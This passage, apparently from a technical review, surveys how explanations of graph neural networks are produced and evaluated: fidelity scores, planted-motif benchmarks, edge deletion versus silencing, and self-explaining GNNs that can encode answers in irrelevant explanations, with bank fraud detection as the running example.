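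Soft masks have a different problem, which Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, call scale drift. When a mask lowers an edge's weight, it removes information from the message but also makes the message smaller. If a mask halves every message in a linear network, a signal that passes through three layers arrives at an eighth of its original size. The output may then fall because the signal is smaller, whether or not the edge carried anything important. The researchers found scale drift even when they masked everything except the known correct explanation.

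NICE mixes each message $m$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size:

$$\sqrt{\rho}\, m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, \epsilon$$

At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise, but the message's average squared size is the same at every $\rho$. NICE learns how much of each message it has to restore to recover the original answer. It then scores the edges with a version of Integrated Gradients that moves from pure noise to that partly restored state. On eight molecular benchmarks, it ranked first on average at finding the atoms and bonds known to be responsible. A random message is still unlike anything a real molecule would produce, so NICE removes one side effect of masking but doesn't make the altered graph realistic.

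### Cost and access

The choice of method depends partly on how much access the bank has to the model. A bank that buys predictions from a supplier may receive only outputs, while one that built the GNN can also compute gradients and read embeddings.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-edge deletion | Would the output change without this edge? | Outputs | One run per edge |
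| Gradient | How fast does the output change as this edge weakens? | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | What is this edge's share of the output? | Gradients | One backward pass per step along the path |
| Sampled Shapley values | What is this edge's share of the output? | Outputs | Often thousands of runs |
| GNNExplainer | Which small part is enough? | Gradients | 16.2 seconds per molecule |
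| PGExplainer | Which small part is enough, judging by many cases? | Gradients and embeddings | 362 seconds of training, then 0.02 seconds per molecule |
| SubgraphX | Which connected group contributes most? | Outputs | 77.8 seconds per molecule |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Which deletions would reverse the output? | Gradients | Grows with the square of the number of nodes in the receptive field |
| XGNN | What pattern does the model link to a class? | Outputs and hand-written rules | Training an agent |
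| GNNInterpreter | What pattern does the model link to a class? | Gradients, embeddings and training graphs | Usually under a minute per class |
| GLGExplainer | What rule reproduces the model's answers? | Outputs and explanation subgraphs for many cases | Explaining those cases first |

Yuan and colleagues measured the timings in seconds on molecules with about 25 atoms. Newer hardware would be faster, but the ratios are still informative. For 1,000 molecules, PGExplainer would take a little over six minutes including its training, GNNExplainer four and a half hours and SubgraphX almost 22 hours. PGExplainer's total time falls below GNNExplainer's after 23 molecules. Computing the Shapley values in SubgraphX without sampling took more than ten hours for a single molecule.

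An analyst with a few minutes per case would have time to run any of the single-case methods if the flagged account's receptive field were as small as one of these molecules. If it contains thousands of accounts, she may be limited to gradients or a trained PGExplainer. Gradients can give two decisive payments a score of zero, and PGExplainer may miss a scheme that was not in its training data. For the most important flags, the bank could run a slower method overnight and compare the results.

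## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the network?

Nobody can look up the true reason for a GNN's output, so researchers estimate faithfulness indirectly. They usually change the graph based on the explanation and check whether the output responds as expected. The resulting fidelity scores can help compare explanation methods, but the same explanation can score well or badly depending on how the researchers changed the graph.

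### Two fidelity scores

If an explanation marks the payments that mattered, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only them should change it very little. Two scores measure this. With $G_i$ for the whole graph in case $i$ and $S_i$ for the explanation subgraph, they are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big]$$

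where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. As *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) explains, a high Fid⁺ means that the explanation was necessary for the answer, and a low Fid⁻ means that it was sufficient.

Suppose the model gives a flagged account a 0.95 probability of fraud, and the explanation marks four of the account's 20 payments. Without those four, the probability falls to 0.30, so Fid⁺ is 0.65. With only those four, it is 0.90, so Fid⁻ is 0.05. Some researchers combine the two in a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of Fid⁺ and 1 − Fid⁻, which is 0.77 here.

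Other versions count how often the predicted label changes, as in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026). If the model flags accounts above 0.5, removing the four payments changes the label, and this case counts as 1. If the probability had fallen only to 0.55, the case would count as 0, although the payments clearly mattered. Most papers treat Fid⁺ as a measure of necessity, but *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) calls it "sufficiency".

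Neither score penalises an explanation for being too long. If the account in the earlier example had made 18 ordinary payments that the model ignores, as well as its two payments to accounts closed for fraud, an explanation listing all 20 would score no worse than one listing only those two.

| Explanation | Both payments necessary: Fid⁺, Fid⁻ | Either payment enough: Fid⁺, Fid⁻ |
| --- | --- | --- |
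| One payment to a closed account | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Both payments to closed accounts | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| All 20 payments | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

An explanation that marks all 20 payments gets a perfect score but doesn't show the analyst which ones matter, so researchers have to compare explanations of the same size. The table also shows why they need both scores. If either payment alone is enough for the network's prediction, an explanation with only one of them is correctly described as unnecessary by Fid⁺ and sufficient by Fid⁻.

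Methods that do well on one measure may do badly on another. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods on several measures and found that none was best on all of them. It also tested explanations of fraud in eBay's transaction graphs.

### Planted answers

Researchers can check an explanation without removing anything if they already know the right one, and they often build artificial graphs for this purpose. In BA-2Motifs, a popular benchmark, each graph consists of a random part with a small motif attached, either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle on top) or a five-node ring. The network classifies each graph by its motif, and the researchers check whether the explanation marks that motif.

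However, the network may tell the graphs apart another way. A house has six connections and a ring has five, so if the random parts all have the same number of connections, a network could classify every graph correctly by counting connections. A faithful explanation of that network would credit every connection equally and do badly on the test, while an unfaithful explanation that marked the house would get a perfect score.

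Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that no explanation method should be expected to find the planted edges if the GNN doesn't use them. The network might rely on only part of the motif, or on one of several pieces of evidence that are each enough to predict the answer. The same problem affects real molecules, where the "right" explanation is chemists' account of what makes a molecule mutagenic, and the network may have learned something else.

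A network that performs badly has probably not learned to use the planted evidence. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) put two houses in every graph, so that a graph's size couldn't reveal the answer, and had the network classify the houses as close together or far apart. The planted explanation consists of both houses and the shortest path between them. Graph isomorphism networks were right only 62% of the time with two rounds of message passing, but 100% of the time with five. An explanation that marked the whole path would probably misdescribe how the two-round networks reached many of their answers.

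The way researchers measure the match can also make a method look better than it is. Many use the AUC, which is the chance that a random planted edge gets a higher score than a random other edge. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, six of them planted, and a method ranks 20 irrelevant edges above all six. Its AUC is 0.98, but an analyst who looked at the top six edges would see none of the planted ones. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common pitfalls in how researchers generate artificial data, choose evaluation metrics, and present the finished explanation.

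Planted answers are still useful when the network is accurate and the designers have ruled out other ways to reach the correct prediction. Otherwise, a good match mainly shows that the explanation looks right to someone who knows the task, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Fidelity scores don't need a planted answer, but they depend on how the model responds to graphs with parts removed. In MUTAG, a standard set of molecules, the accepted explanation for mutagenicity is often a nitro group, which has only two bonds. To compute Fid⁻, researchers feed those two bonds to a network trained only on whole molecules. If the prediction changes, the explanation may be bad, or the network may be unable to handle such a small fragment.

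This effect can be large in other kinds of network. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) blacked out random parts of photographs and measured an image classifier's accuracy, which fell from 73% to 57% with 5% of the input missing, and to 42% with 10% missing. An explanation that marked random pixels would therefore have scored fairly well on Fid⁺. A text classifier lost less than three percentage points in the same test, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

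One remedy is to remove less. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, proposed scores that delete a random 10% of the edges in question and average the result over many draws. If $R_\alpha(\cdot)$ picks each edge with probability $\alpha$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(G \setminus R_{\alpha_1}(S))\big] \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(G) - f(S \cup R_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus S))\big]$$

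with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$. Setting them to 1 and 0 gives back the original scores.

To test this, the researchers damaged planted motifs by dropping some of the right edges and adding wrong ones. They knew how far each damaged explanation was from the planted one, so they could check whether Fid⁺ fell as the damage increased. A correlation of −1 between Fid⁺ and the damage means that Fid⁺ ranked the explanations perfectly, and +1 means that it ranked them in reverse order.

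| Dataset | GCN, original Fid⁺ | GCN, partial removal | GIN, original Fid⁺ | GIN, partial removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The original score was close to useless in several cases, and partial removal corrected nearly all of them. The exception was the graph isomorphism network (GIN) on Tree-Grid, where both scores rated the worst explanations highest. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this network generalises poorly on that task. It may also have relied on something other than the planted grid, in which case the scores could have been correct despite disagreeing with the planted answer. The test has the weakness that Faber and colleagues pointed out, because it treats the planted motifs as the truth.

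Partial removal takes 50 runs of the model per case in this experiment, while the original score takes one. It also tends to give evidence a low score when other evidence would be enough for the same prediction. In the example of the two payments to closed accounts, suppose each payment is deleted with a probability of 10%. If both are necessary for the flag, it disappears whenever at least one is deleted, which happens 19% of the time, so the score is 0.19. If either is enough, the flag disappears only when both are deleted, and the score is 0.01. The original Fid⁺ would be 1 in both cases. Someone who saw only the 0.01 might conclude that the explanation was false.

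Another remedy is to train the network on inputs with missing pieces. F-Fidelity further trains a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% missing at random, then tests explanations on the copy, never removing more than that 10%. The image classifier's copy was still 73% accurate with 10% of the input missing. But the copy is a slightly different model, and Zheng and colleagues found that the more they removed during this extra training, the less often it agreed with the original. They tested the method on images, time series and text, so it is less clear how well it works on GNNs.

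*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) tests an explanation by removing its edges from the graphs and training the GNN further on what remains. If the network does just as well afterwards, those edges held little information that it couldn't get elsewhere. By this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than picking edges at random. But the retrained network may rely on different information from the original. If someone removed the sender's balance from Sharma's fraud data and the retrained model did nearly as well using other fields, the balance would look unimportant, even though the original model had relied on it.

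Retraining can also leak the correct label to the network. If an explanation method removes a triangle from fraudulent accounts and a chain from legitimate ones, the retrained network can learn to tell them apart by what is missing. Because each explanation method removes different edges, researchers also have to train a separate network for every method they compare.

A test can also change the features of nodes and leave their connections alone. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) describes one that swaps in features from random nodes of the same graph and averages the output over ten shuffles. In a payment network, an account in the explanation might get another account's age and balance. The resulting combination of features and connections may still be unlike anything in the training data. The test also reveals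 little about the connections, since they stay in place.

Before adopting any of these remedies, a bank can check how serious the problem is by deleting a random 5% or 10% of payments from its test data and measuring how much the model's accuracy falls. Zheng and colleagues recommend a check of this kind. If accuracy barely falls, the simple scores may be good enough for small explanations.

### What does it mean to remove an edge?

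An edge can be removed in two ways, and even a network that copes well with missing edges can give different answers depending on which is used. Deleting the edge takes the connection out of the graph, and the network recalculates everything that depends on how many connections a node has. Silencing it keeps the connection but replaces the message it carries with zero. Di Mauro and colleagues showed that the choice of method can change which explanation gets the better fidelity score.

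Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, which are 6, 3 and 3.

| | Messages | Mean | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All edges intact | 6, 3, 3 | 4 | 12 |
| First two edges deleted | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First two edges silenced | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a node averages three messages and gets 4. Deleting two of its edges leaves one message, so the average becomes 3. Silencing the same edges sets their messages to zero, but the node still divides by three, so the average becomes 1. The two edges therefore seem to be worth 1 point or 3 points, depending on how they are removed.

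Whether an edge appears to count for or against the answer can depend on which kind of removal is used. Deleting only the second edge raises the mean from 4 to 4.5, because the node loses a below-average message. Silencing that edge lowers the mean to 3. An analyst could therefore see the same payment marked as a reason to suspect the account or to trust it.

A sum avoids this because adding zero doesn't change it. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two kinds of removal always give the same output if zero messages never affect the aggregated value, which rules out the mean, and if removing an edge never changes the weights of the remaining edges. The graph isomorphism network meets both conditions because it adds up its neighbours' messages with equal weight. The graph convolutional network (GCN) fails the second condition because its weights depend on how many connections each node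 has. Attention networks also fail it because their weights for a node's neighbours add up to 1, so removing one neighbour increases the weights of the others.

The choice between deleting and silencing edges also arises when producing an explanation, because many methods remove or weaken edges to work out which ones matter. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients to build two rankings of the edges in each graph. They weakened edges before the network calculated its weights for one ranking, which imitates deletion, and weakened the messages afterwards for the other, which imitates silencing. They then tested each ranking with both deletion and silencing, removing the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of edges, and measured how far the score for the model's original answer fell. A larger total fall meant higher fidelity.

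The experiment covered nine datasets, four artificial and five real, including molecules and online discussions. The networks were GINs, GCNs and a newer kind of attention network called GATv2, with two to five layers. Each combination of dataset and network type had 40 trained models, with explanations for up to 50 test graphs per model.

For all nine GIN combinations, the two kinds of removal gave results that differed by less than 0.00001, as the proof predicts. These combinations served as a check on the software, since a larger gap would have pointed to a mistake.

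Eleven of the other combinations had networks accurate enough to study. In 10 of them, the relative scores of the two rankings depended on the kind of removal. In nine, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal used to produce it. For GCNs on the Mutagenicity molecules, for example, the deletion-based ranking scored 0.89 higher when the researchers deleted edges, and the silencing-based one scored 0.22 higher when they silenced them. A developer who builds and tests an explanation method with the same kind of removal may therefore unintentionally give it an advantage.

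The pattern did not hold on every task. On the task with two houses, the silencing-based ranking did better under both kinds of removal, by 1.24 under silencing but only 0.11 under deletion. On BA-2Motifs there was no clear overall effect, and the estimate changed sign between two-layer networks and deeper ones.

Other choices affected the results too. A GNN usually treats a two-way connection as two arrows, one in each direction, and the main analysis removed the arrows separately. When the researchers removed both arrows together, all 11 combinations showed the dependence. When they measured the original answer's lead over the alternatives instead of its raw score, nine did. When they measured its probability, 10 did again, but the set of combinations was different.

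Di Mauro and colleagues also tested GNNExplainer, with less consistent results. The same ranking got clearly different scores under deletion and silencing in seven of the 11 combinations. But when they built a separate version of the ranking for each kind of removal, each version scored better than the other under its own kind in only four combinations. GNNExplainer often gave quite different rankings when they restarted it on the same graph, and training it for longer didn't reliably fix this.

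The researchers don't claim that deletion or silencing is the correct choice, or that a larger fall in the output means a better explanation. Deletion can produce impossible molecules, and silencing can put the network into internal states that never occurred in training. The attention networks in the comparison were all trained on molecules, and the researchers settled some details of the analysis after seeing earlier results, so "10 of 11" is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs elsewhere. Every task also concerned a whole graph, so the results don't show how large the effect is for predictions about single accounts.

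The right kind of removal depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know whether the system would have flagged the account if a payment had never happened should ask for deletion, because without that payment the account would have had one fewer partner. A developer who wants to know what information passed along the payment may prefer silencing. If a report gives one number without saying which question it answers, neither can use it with confidence.

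### Scoring explanations by what a new network learns from them

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a score that doesn't require removing edges. They reason that an explanation that identifies the real cause of a property should help a new network perform well on unfamiliar data.

They first look for a pattern that a method's explanations have in common, and mark it wherever it occurs in the training graphs. They then train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes. Finally, they test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules, and compare it with a GNN trained without the penalty:

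$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy with guidance} - \text{accuracy without}}{\text{accuracy without}} \times 100\%$$

If the ordinary network is 80% accurate on the unfamiliar graphs and the guided one 84%, the score is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks to compare eight explanation methods on two artificial and two molecular datasets. Planted or expert explanations usually improved a new network, by up to about 10.6% in the main results. On mutagenic molecules, most explanation methods also helped, but much less. One gradient-based method made the new network worse in two of four tests.

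Some scores reflect the procedure more than the explanations. Many methods scored exactly zero on graphs with planted triangles. The pattern their explanations shared was often just a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node and the guidance had no effect. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the score reported for each test is the highest of three results. If guidance had no real effect and each result were equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest of three would be positive seven times out of eight.

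More importantly for an overseer, this score measures whether an explanation is true to the task, which can conflict with being true to the network. An explanation showing that Sharma's early fraud model relied on the sender's balance would probably score low, because a new network relying on the balance would do badly on real payments. The score is more useful to a chemist who wants to learn what makes molecules toxic than to an analyst who wants to know what her system is doing.

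### What to ask about a fidelity number

Suppose a supplier tells the bank that its explanations have a fidelity of 0.65. The bank should first ask what this number measures, since it could be the drop in the probability of fraud or the share of accounts whose label changed. It should also ask how many payments the explanations contain, and whether the supplier deleted them or silenced them. Unless the network simply adds up messages, the supplier should report the fidelity for both methods.

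The most useful comparison for this number is the result of removing the same number of randomly chosen payments from the same model in the same way. If removing four random payments lowers the probability by 0.60, the explanation has added very little. A comparison with a rival's product is much weaker evidence. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns that these scores are unreliable across different models, whose outputs may be on different scales. A low score is also ambiguous because it may reflect how badly the model handles altered graphs, as *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) notes.

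The bank should also ask for repeated runs, at least for methods that start from random weights. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* that small changes to a graph can drastically alter the explanation even when the prediction stays the same.

Finally, an average fidelity score can hide poor explanations in the cases that matter most to an overseer. Suppose the supplier tested 1,000 flags, of which 900 were right and 100 were wrong. If fidelity was 0.70 for the right flags and 0.20 for the wrong ones, the average is still 0.65. The explanations would then be much less faithful for the flags the analyst should override. A bank that keeps a record of past errors can ask the supplier to score the explanations for those errors separately.

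## Are graph neural networks that produce their own explanations more reliable?

A GNN that produces its own explanation avoids some problems of post-hoc methods, but the explanation can still be false. In the most common design, one part of the network selects an explanation subgraph and another part predicts from it. The selected subgraph may not show why the network reached its answer. Other designs offer stronger guarantees, but they work for fewer tasks or are somewhat less accurate.

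### The case for building the explanation in

A post-hoc method has to reconstruct what a finished model did, often by feeding the model altered graphs unlike any in its training data. In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) cites her for the observation that an explanation can become as complex as the model. With an interpretable model, such as the points system for new accounts described earlier, the analyst can see how the model works directly from its points instead of having to reconstruct it.

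Self-explaining GNNs apply this idea to part of a network. An extractor reads the whole graph, gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and selects the highest-scoring ones as the explanation subgraph. A classifier then predicts from that subgraph:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

Here $e$ is the extractor and $g$ is the classifier. Developers train the two together, typically rewarding correct answers and penalising large explanations. If the explanation contains four of an account's 20 payments, the classifier should not have used the other 16. But both parts are neural networks that a person can't read, so the design is much less transparent than a points system.

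In practice, the classifier often receives more of the graph than the formula suggests. Many of these networks only weaken the messages along low-scoring edges instead of deleting the edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports an average edge score of 0.89 in one graph attention network trained on the Mutagenicity molecules. CAL, a design based on causal reasoning, uses the full graph for its final prediction.

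In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) had already found limitations both in self-explaining networks and in the measures of their faithfulness.

### A correct answer with an irrelevant explanation

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-explaining GNN can badly mislead. In its example, a network has to decide whether a graph contains more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which have no connections and are irrelevant to the answer.

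Suppose a graph has five blue nodes, three red, one violet and one green, and the network must decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The extractor compares the two counts and marks the violet node as the explanation. The classifier has learned that violet means "more blue", so it gives the right answer. If two of the blue nodes were red instead, the extractor would mark the green node, and the classifier would answer "not more blue". The network always answers correctly, but the node it gives as its explanation is irrelevant to the question.

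Every graph has a violet node, so its presence can't have determined the classification, though someone reading the explanation would think it had. The extractor determined the class itself and passed it to the classifier as a coded signal.

This is the same loophole as in the earlier example of salary and rent payments. In a self-explaining GNN, the classifier and extractor are trained together, so they can develop a shared code. GNNExplainer largely avoids this because the model it explains never learned such a code.

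Training can even favour the code. SMGNN, a design that penalises the size of the explanation, adds the following penalty to its loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} p_u$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes, $p_u$ is the relevance score of node $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a graph of 40 nodes with $\lambda = 0.4$, marking only the violet node costs 0.01. Marking all 38 red and blue nodes, which the answer really depends on, costs 0.38. If both versions of the network classify every graph correctly, the one with the irrelevant explanation has the lower loss.

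Azzolin and colleagues proved a general version of this for five designs, including SMGNN and CAL. Suppose every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each possible answer, and the extractor gives each node either the highest or the lowest possible score and must mark at least one. Then a network can achieve the best possible loss while explaining each answer with only that answer's marker. The theorem doesn't show how often training produces such a network.

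A second theorem covers more realistic graphs, in which markers can be groups of nodes. No single marker has to appear in every graph, but each graph must contain at least one marker for its correct answer. If the markers are no larger than the true explanation, the code does at least as well on the training objective as that explanation. In a bank's data, common items such as salary, rent and phone payments might serve as markers.

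The code is also arbitrary. A second network could use violet for "not more blue" and be equally accurate, so an analyst who had learned what the explanations usually meant could misread them after the bank retrained its model. Azzolin and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the training can deliberately make a network produce false explanations, even plausible ones, usually with little loss of accuracy. Such explanations can hide the use of a protected attribute such as gender.

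### Can fidelity scores catch a false explanation?

Azzolin and colleagues tested fidelity scores on networks they had trained to give explanations known to be false, rather than by checking the scores against planted explanations. For each score, they tried up to 50 changes to a graph and rejected the explanation if any change produced a result that a true explanation would rule out. Since every explanation was false, they would have rejected them all with a perfectly reliable score.

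| How the score changes the graph | Red and blue nodes | Handwritten digits | MUTAG molecules | Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes the explanation (Fid⁺) | 20% | 58% | 5% | 44% |
| Keeps only the explanation (Fid⁻) | 12% | 88% | 59% | 8% |
| Deletes some edges outside the explanation | 0% | 99% | 72% | 4% |
| Swaps the rest of the graph for part of another | 0% | 99% | 99% | 14% |
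| EST, the new test | 48% | 100% | 96% | 54% |

The table shows the share of false explanations from SMGNN that each score rejected. No older score worked well on all four tasks. Deleting edges didn't help on the first task because it doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Keeping only the explanation can also fail there. If the explanation is the green node, the reduced graph has no red or blue nodes, so blue still has no majority and the answer stays the same.

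The new test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation $R$ and adds back any selection of the rest of the graph $G$. It then looks for the largest change in the network's answer:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $G'$ is any graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original graph, and $d$ measures how much two answers differ. If the explanation is enough for the answer, adding more of the original graph should not change it. In the graph with five blue and three red nodes, $G'$ could contain the violet node, one blue node and two red ones. Red nodes would then outnumber blue ones and the answer would change, so the explanation would fail the test.

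A large graph has too many possible selections to try them all, so passing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is true. If the test kept or dropped each of those eight coloured nodes at random, it would reverse the majority about 14% of the time, and 50 attempts would almost certainly reverse it at least once. With 30 blue nodes and 10 red ones, it would do so only about once in 3,000 attempts. This may be part of why EST missed half of the false explanations on the first task. With more attempts, it rejected about 65% of them.

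EST can also reject a true explanation. The network's answer may change only because a selection of nodes is very unlike the training data, and one change is enough for a rejection. Azzolin and colleagues tolerate these false alarms because they consider it worse to accept a false explanation. The test also can't detect when an explanation includes irrelevant parts of the graph. An explanation that marks the entire graph always passes, because there is nothing left to add.

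### False explanations without any manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues then trained SMGNN, GSAT and DIR with their normal objectives. GSAT limits how much information the explanation carries about the graph, and DIR keeps a fixed share of the graph. The settings favoured short explanations but didn't specify what the networks should mark.

| Task | Design | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the explanations typically marked |
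| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

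In the digit task, each image becomes a graph whose nodes are small patches. SMGNN could classify most of the digits correctly while marking patches of background as its explanation. It ranked a random digit patch above a random background patch only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. An older score, based on deleting edges at random, rejected 95.5% of these explanations, so EST was not the only way to find the problem.

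Accuracy was little help in spotting poor explanations. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, the three designs were within two percentage points of one another in accuracy, but one mostly marked punctuation and common words, one marked emotional words and one marked everything. GSAT's perfect result with EST on this task is an example of the test failing to detect padding.

These experiments don't show how often false explanations arise in practice. The researchers made DIR keep only 1% to 10% of the graph, far less than usual. Their networks also had an extra step that gave every node a summary of the whole graph. With only ordinary message passing, a node without connections would receive no information about other nodes, so the extractor couldn't use it as a code for the majority colour. But connected markers could still encode anything within their receptive field.

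Relaxing the pressure for short explanations can make them unstable. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that networks with weak limits on explanation size padded their explanations with irrelevant parts of the graph, and that this padding differed when the researchers repeated the training from another random start. A developer therefore has to find a setting strict enough to prevent padding but not so strict that it encourages a code.

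### Training a network to repeat its explanation

One proposed remedy is to feed the explanation back into the network. If the explanation contains what mattered, the extractor should mark the same edges again. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that existing networks often don't mark the same edges, mostly because their scores for unimportant edges change. They train a network normally, freeze the part that computes the node embeddings, and then train the extractor and classifier further with a penalty for any difference between the first explanation and the second.

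This often improves explanations without reducing accuracy. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises*, it lowered the average edge score of SMGNN's explanations on Mutagenicity from 0.21 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.2%. But a network can also repeat its explanation perfectly by marking everything, as a graph attention network did on the same molecules.

| Training | Average edge score | Important edge outranks an unimportant one | Predictions changed when using only the explanation | Accuracy |
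| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.89 | 91.7% | 0.4% | 93.0% |
| With self-consistency | 1.00 | 81.8% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| With self-consistency and a size penalty | 0.10 | 98.3% | 0.6% | 91.2% |

Self-consistency gave this network a perfect fidelity score but made its explanation worse. Adding a size penalty solved the problem here, but size penalties also encourage the use of codes.

Self-consistency can't rule out a code either. Suppose that when the extractor in the colour example finds only one of the green and violet nodes, it marks that node. If it receives the violet node alone, it marks violet again and the classifier repeats its answer, so the explanation is perfectly self-consistent even though it is irrelevant. The reported improvements also come from tasks where standard training already ranked most of the important edges correctly, so they don't show that the method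 can repair explanations like the ones SMGNN produced for the digits.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* tries to explain why the scores are unstable. Feeding the explanation back weakens some edges, which changes the messages that nearby nodes receive. This changes the embeddings that the extractor uses to score edges. The researchers suggest that the network learns a firm signal for or against some edges, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings. They present this as a hypothesis that fits their results.

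The method uses the instability to correct explanations without retraining the network. If an edge scores 0.8 the first time and 0.3 the second, the method can multiply the first score by one minus the change, which gives 0.4. An edge that goes from 0.70 to 0.68 keeps a score of about 0.69 and now ranks above the first edge. In the main experiments, this improved the ranking of edges in all 16 combinations of design and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and took only 4% to 6% more computing time. However, the classifier didn't base its prediction on the corrected explanation, so the network loses the feature that was supposed to make it trustworthy. A developer can restore that feature by retraining the classifier on the corrected explanations.

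*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a related method that also feeds the scores back for a second evaluation. This method improved explanations on several benchmarks.

### Combining a subgraph with a readable rule

A subgraph can't express some reasons for a prediction. For example, "there are more blue nodes than red ones" is a fact about the whole graph, so marking a few nodes can't show it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues worked out when the smallest subgraph that produces the same prediction is a good explanation.

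Explaining a prediction by the smallest part of the graph that gets the same answer works well if the model looks for a motif, which is a small pattern of connections. Suppose a model flags any payment network that contains three accounts paying one another in a ring. One such ring explains the flag, because adding other accounts and payments can't change the answer. But suppose the model flags only networks where every account has made or received a payment. A single payment between two accounts is flagged on its own, so it would be the explanation, even though adding an account with no payments would change the answer. A model that flagged any network with at least one payment would have the same explanation, so an analyst couldn't use it to tell the two models apart.

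Even for motifs, the guarantee depends on an accurate network whose classifier gives the right answer for every fragment of a graph. The colour code breaks this condition because the classifier treats a violet node by itself as if it had more blue nodes than red ones.

An alternative, the Dual-Channel GNN, runs a self-explaining GNN alongside a simple linear model that adds up the features of all the nodes. A small, readable network combines the two results and learns how much to use each. On the red and blue graphs, it relied on the linear model alone and was 100% accurate, and its weights could be read as the correct rule. When the task was to find graphs with both a ring and at least two red nodes, it used both channels, and switching off either one reduced accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 60%.

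Adding the second, linear channel to a self-explaining GNN reduced its accuracy little, if at all. On the MUTAG molecules, the combined networks were 79% to 80% accurate, compared with 78% to 79% without the linear channel and 81% for an ordinary GNN. Results varied more on unfamiliar graphs. In one test, the linear channel raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82%, but in another, accuracy fell from 62% to 43%.

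The guarantee covers only the linear channel, whose weights show exactly what it does. The GNN channel can still produce a false explanation. When the network doesn't use the GNN channel, a developer may not need a GNN. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, and on sentences, Dual-Channel networks often used only the linear channel and did slightly better than the self-explaining GNNs.

### Contributions that add up exactly

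Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do without an extractor. They change the network's internal units so that its output is exactly the sum of contributions from each feature of each node. Each unit compares its input $x$, a list of numbers, with a learned direction $w$. With the setting they recommend, its output has the size

$$\|x\|\cos^2\theta$$

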